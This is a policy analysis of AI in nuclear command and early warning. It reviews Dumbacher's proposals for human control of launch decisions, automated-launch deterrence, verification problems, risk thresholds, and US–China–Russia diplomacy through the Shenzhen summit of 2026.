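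Lin's approach would keep useful systems that a general ban would exclude, including some that might prevent a false alarm, but it needs officials who can assess each system honestly and refuse a bad one. A ban is simpler to enforce, so the choice between the two depends partly on how much one trusts those officials.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning if governments used it properly, but could have "world-ending effects" if they did not. Two years later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they said that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Their example of continuing work was cybersecurity for nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), which Dumbacher would allow.

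### Automated launch as a threat

Dumbacher treats a machine that decides to launch as a danger that US policy already guards against. But a government might want such a machine, or want others to believe it has one. A nuclear-armed country is hard to threaten convincingly, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz argued in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that handing the launch to a computer could make the threat more believable, since the consequences would not deter a computer unless someone programmed it to take them into account. They compared this to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

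A survey of 800 British adults tested the idea with a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. People who read the automated version thought Russian nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely. Of that group, 20% strongly opposed a NATO response, compared with 11% of those who read the version in which Putin decided.

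A later experiment gave both versions to 117 British members of Parliament. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the members were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but on average did not find the threat more believable. This is a problem for the theory that automation works by making threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain about their estimates and therefore more cautious.

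Participants also learned from the story that British and US intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would find it hard to prove that its system was on and would have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch and say NATO countries should avoid it because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation.

Their results weaken any assumption that every nuclear state will see human control as in its own interest, but not Dumbacher's concern about early warning. The Russian system in the story launches when its sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft, so a false alarm would start a nuclear war with no officer or president able to question it first.

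## What Dumbacher would add to the promises, and what governments did by 2026

In her *Foreign Affairs* essay, Dumbacher argued that the Trump administration should use its coming National Defense Strategy to repeat the US promise that humans control any decision to launch. She said all nuclear weapons states should commit to the same rule "as a first step". They should then improve their crisis communication channels, she argued, noting that Washington has a hotline to Moscow but none to Beijing.

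The promise Dumbacher asks for covers less than her argument does. She worries mainly about false information reaching the people who decide, but the US reaffirmation and the international agreement would cover only the decision. An administration that adopted her wording would promise less than the Pentagon did in 2022, because the Pentagon's promise also covered the actions that inform the president. She may have chosen the part that other governments would accept soonest.

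A hotline addresses the information problem, because a president who has seen a video of Chinese mobilisation could ask Xi whether it is real. But Dumbacher overstates what is missing, because the US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. Chinese officials have sometimes declined American calls when relations were tense, and a second line would not make them answer. Both sides would also need a way to confirm who is speaking, because software can now imitate a leader's voice.

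### Checks inside the US government

Dumbacher wants intelligence agencies to track which of their information came from AI and to agree on a standard way of telling policymakers when data is synthetic or augmented. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already adds a disclosure to reports that contain machine-generated content. She also wants analysts, policymakers and their staffs to learn to doubt anything they cannot immediately verify, much as companies train employees to spot targeted phishing emails. On critical national security calls, she wants participants to consider only verified and unaltered data.

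Labels help with material that the agencies produce themselves, but not with a video the president finds on a phone. Dumbacher concedes that policymakers may trust their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment. When missiles seem to be on their way, some data will still be unverified, and officials who strictly followed the rule for conference calls would have to ignore it even if it was correct.

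She also gives two examples of checks that policymakers might place on the president. They could require future presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, and they could set aside time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind the decision.

Requiring the president to confer with others is weaker than requiring their consent, since the president could hear every objection and launch anyway. But people outside the president's staff would hear the evidence, and one of them might ask where it came from. In her CFR explainer, Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. She still thinks the current Congress is unlikely to pass a law limiting first strikes, and even less likely to pass one limiting retaliation.

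### Accuracy before speed

Dumbacher argues that accuracy should come before speed because the United States has "capable second-strike options", meaning forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate. A president who waited out a real attack would still have submarines to retaliate with, but nobody can recall a missile launched on a false alarm.

A short calculation, which is not Dumbacher's, shows when waiting is better than launching. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *W* the harm done by launching on a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm done by waiting when the alarm is real. Waiting is better when (1 − *p*)*W* > *pL*, that is, when *p* < *W*/(*W* + *L*). If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 20 times as bad as losing the chance to fire before impact, the president should wait unless the alarm is more than about 95% likely to be real. If the two harms are equal,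 the threshold drops to 50%. Dumbacher's argument depends on survivable forces because they keep *L* small.

The calculation treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but the main objection to delay is that it could make an attack more likely. An adversary who expects the president to wait may think a first strike is more likely to succeed, especially one aimed at the president and the communications links to the submarines.

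Dumbacher takes this objection seriously when she discusses a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would choose to retaliate while the missiles were in flight but order the military to wait until a set hour. She writes that its "deterrence and assurance problems" make the military unlikely to adopt it, but she doesn't say what they are. Presumably an adversary could use the delay to destroy more weapons or bargain for a cancellation, and allies who rely on US protection might doubt that the retaliation would come.

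It is unclear whether her own validation period would apply to retaliation. She proposes it alongside consultation on first strikes, where a delay does little harm because no missiles are on the way. But in the next sentence she appeals to second-strike forces, which matter most when the United States is under attack. If the period covered retaliation and lasted longer than a missile's half-hour flight, the president would have to wait out every attack before retaliating, which current policy allows but does not require.

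### Inspecting software

Neither the essay nor the explainer proposes a way to check whether a government is keeping its promise on AI. Dumbacher may have proposed one elsewhere, since the Council on Foreign Relations also lists work by its experts, including her, in *War on the Rocks*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *The New York Times*, and at an Arms Control Association conference.

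For weapons, Dumbacher puts a high value on verification. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) draws on her interviews with four arms control negotiators and nuclear policy experts about the consequences of its expiry. The treaty capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side let the other's inspectors onto its nuclear bases, exchanged data regularly, promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and took disputes to a standing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Negotiators even specified the "two rolls of adhesive tape" an inspector could bring.

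The two countries made 18 inspection visits a year until the pandemic and never resumed them. Dumbacher writes that without these visits the United States could not verify Russian compliance with a new political agreement. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told her that intelligence estimates become less precise without inspections and that commanders then "probably ask for more stuff". Similarly, a government that cannot tell whether a rival has automated its warning system may assume that it has, and automate its own.

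Software is much harder to inspect than missiles. A government could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. A machine learning system's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, so inspectors could not learn how it behaves by reading the code. They would have to test it, and their tests would show a rival which inputs it could use to fool the system.

Even with perfect access to the software, inspectors could not verify the human part of the promise, because the code does not show whether an officer studies an alarm or approves it out of habit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin concluded that verification would remain "daunting even with highly intrusive inspections", and he thinks international limits on nuclear AI are unlikely for that reason.

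Other parts of New START would be easier to copy. Governments could tell each other which tasks in their warning systems they have automated and meet regularly to raise complaints. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told Dumbacher that a negotiated agreement goes beyond an informal understanding because both sides accept that cheating matters. On that view, a formal pledge on AI would be worth having even without inspectors, though someone would still have to discover any cheating.

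Dumbacher wants any new US–Russian negotiations to cover a data exchange, a standing body for disputes, short-range nuclear weapons, Russia's unusual new delivery systems and a renewed promise not to interfere with satellites. Her list does not include AI, but the satellite promise is relevant to her worry about false alarms, because analysts might suspect an attack if something blinded an early warning satellite.

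### Which states would have to agree

Dumbacher's phrase "all nuclear weapons states" probably refers to all nine countries that have nuclear weapons, which would add India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan to the P5. She counts nine in her explainer, and her essay includes North Korea's missiles among the dangers.

Dumbacher does not say where the nine nuclear-armed states would negotiate. An NPT conference would be a poor choice because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The 2026 conference also ended without consensus on a final document, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), an overview from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. All nine states belong to the UN General Assembly, which in 2025 adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear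 command and control, but its resolutions are not binding.

Smaller talks may be more practical. In her New START article, Dumbacher reports that some experts prefer to negotiate weapons limits with Russia and China separately, because insisting on Chinese participation might be a "poison pill" for a deal with Moscow. On AI, China has already made a statement with the United States, but no equivalent from Russia or India is known.

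### A number for acceptable risk

Dumbacher relies on the Pentagon's own testing and evaluation to keep unsafe AI out of the US system. But in a 2020 report, she and Stoutland found the existing procedures insufficient for digital systems in the nuclear arsenal. She does not say whether they have improved.

Her demand that warning technology meet a higher standard than autonomous drones is also hard to apply. She describes the drone standard as "meaningful human control", but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary by weapon. An engineer could not tell from either phrase how reliable a warning system must be.

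In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published in *War on the Rocks* three weeks after the Biden–Xi statement, Saltini and Pan (2024) proposed instead that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. The limit would apply to the whole system, including the people in it.

In an example with invented numbers, a warning system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, officers pass one in 100 of these to the president as real, and the president launches on one in ten of those. The chance of an accidental launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 each year. New software halves the number of false alarms, but the officers come to trust it and pass on four in 100, so the chance doubles to one in 5,000. A human is in the loop both times, so the new system would still satisfy a promise of human control, but it would exceed a limit of one in 10,000.

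Showing that a system meets such a limit would be very difficult. It would take about 30,000 years without an accident to establish from experience, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of one is below one in 10,000, so engineers would have to estimate the risk from each part of the system separately. They could measure the software's false alarms in simulations and the officers' mistakes in exercises, but nobody knows how often a president would launch on a false report. The risk from spoofing is even harder to estimate, because an adversary looks for the rare input that fools the system. The limit would be most useful for comparing two designs and for making officials ask how new software affects the people who use it.

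### US policy in 2025 and 2026

While Dumbacher was asking for restraint in nuclear systems, the administration was expanding military AI. Its July 2025 action plan called for the Pentagon to use AI "aggressively", and the same month the Pentagon asked Congress for money to add new technologies to NC3. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees. None of this breaks the promise about launch decisions, but it increases the amount of AI-processed information that could reach the people who make those decisions.

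In her New START article, published after the National Defense Strategy came out, Dumbacher quotes the strategy's call for nuclear forces to "modernize and adapt", which she takes as preparation for a larger arsenal. She does not say whether the strategy repeated the promise of human control she had asked for weeks earlier. Its priorities included deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden and expanding the defence industry, according to a bibliography by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The administration is not known to have withdrawn the 2022 promise.

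US officials also showed more interest in limited nuclear strikes. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers. In August, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported on new guidance along those lines. A president considering such a strike during a conventional war might have days to decide, which would be enough time for Dumbacher's validation period. Validation would also be needed, because much of the evidence would come from conventional intelligence systems where AI is spreading fastest.

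Shanahan made a similar point in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech on 11 September. He said the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", including through systems outside the nuclear forces. He called the Biden–Xi statement "an important starting point" and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete measures at their next meeting.

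### China, Russia and the Shenzhen declaration

Trump and Xi met in May 2026 and again that autumn, when Xi came to the White House. Neither meeting is known to have extended the 2024 statement to early warning. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp were still calling China's 2024 commitment a first step.

In October, a few weeks after Xi's visit, Trump said that talks on denuclearisation with Russia and China were under way. A Chinese spokesperson answered that it was "neither fair, reasonable nor realistic" to expect China to take part. Eleanor Atkins and Gerald Brown, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why a Trump-Xi Nuclear Breakthrough at APEC Is Unlikely* (2026), traced this refusal partly to China's smaller arsenal. China has about 600 warheads, against 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. China also relies on secrecy, because an attacker who does not know how many warheads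 it has, or where they are, cannot be sure of destroying them all.

This helps explain why China could accept a statement on AI while rejecting arms control. China can promise that humans will decide without revealing how many weapons it has or where they are, and it remains free to build more. Perry World House thinks agreement may be easier on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear questions, and has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. But inspections of Chinese command systems would threaten the secrecy that China wants to protect, so China would probably refuse a pledge with verification, just as it would a limit on warheads.

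Arms control advocates were by then asking for more than the 2024 sentence. In July, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, spoke about AI and nuclear war to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), published in September, called for nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, and for technical talks. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

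On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for 90 minutes, the first three-way talks between leaders of their countries, according to *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026). Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that they gave no time frame and did not commit to cutting their arsenals.

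Such a dialogue could be a way to propose Dumbacher's "first step" to Russia, and China could discuss it there without negotiating over warheads. Dumbacher had discussed arms control involving both countries ten days earlier on a podcast, Dumbacher and Panda's *What the Midterms Mean for Nuclear Policy* (2026), but she is not known to have commented on the declaration. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states did not take part.
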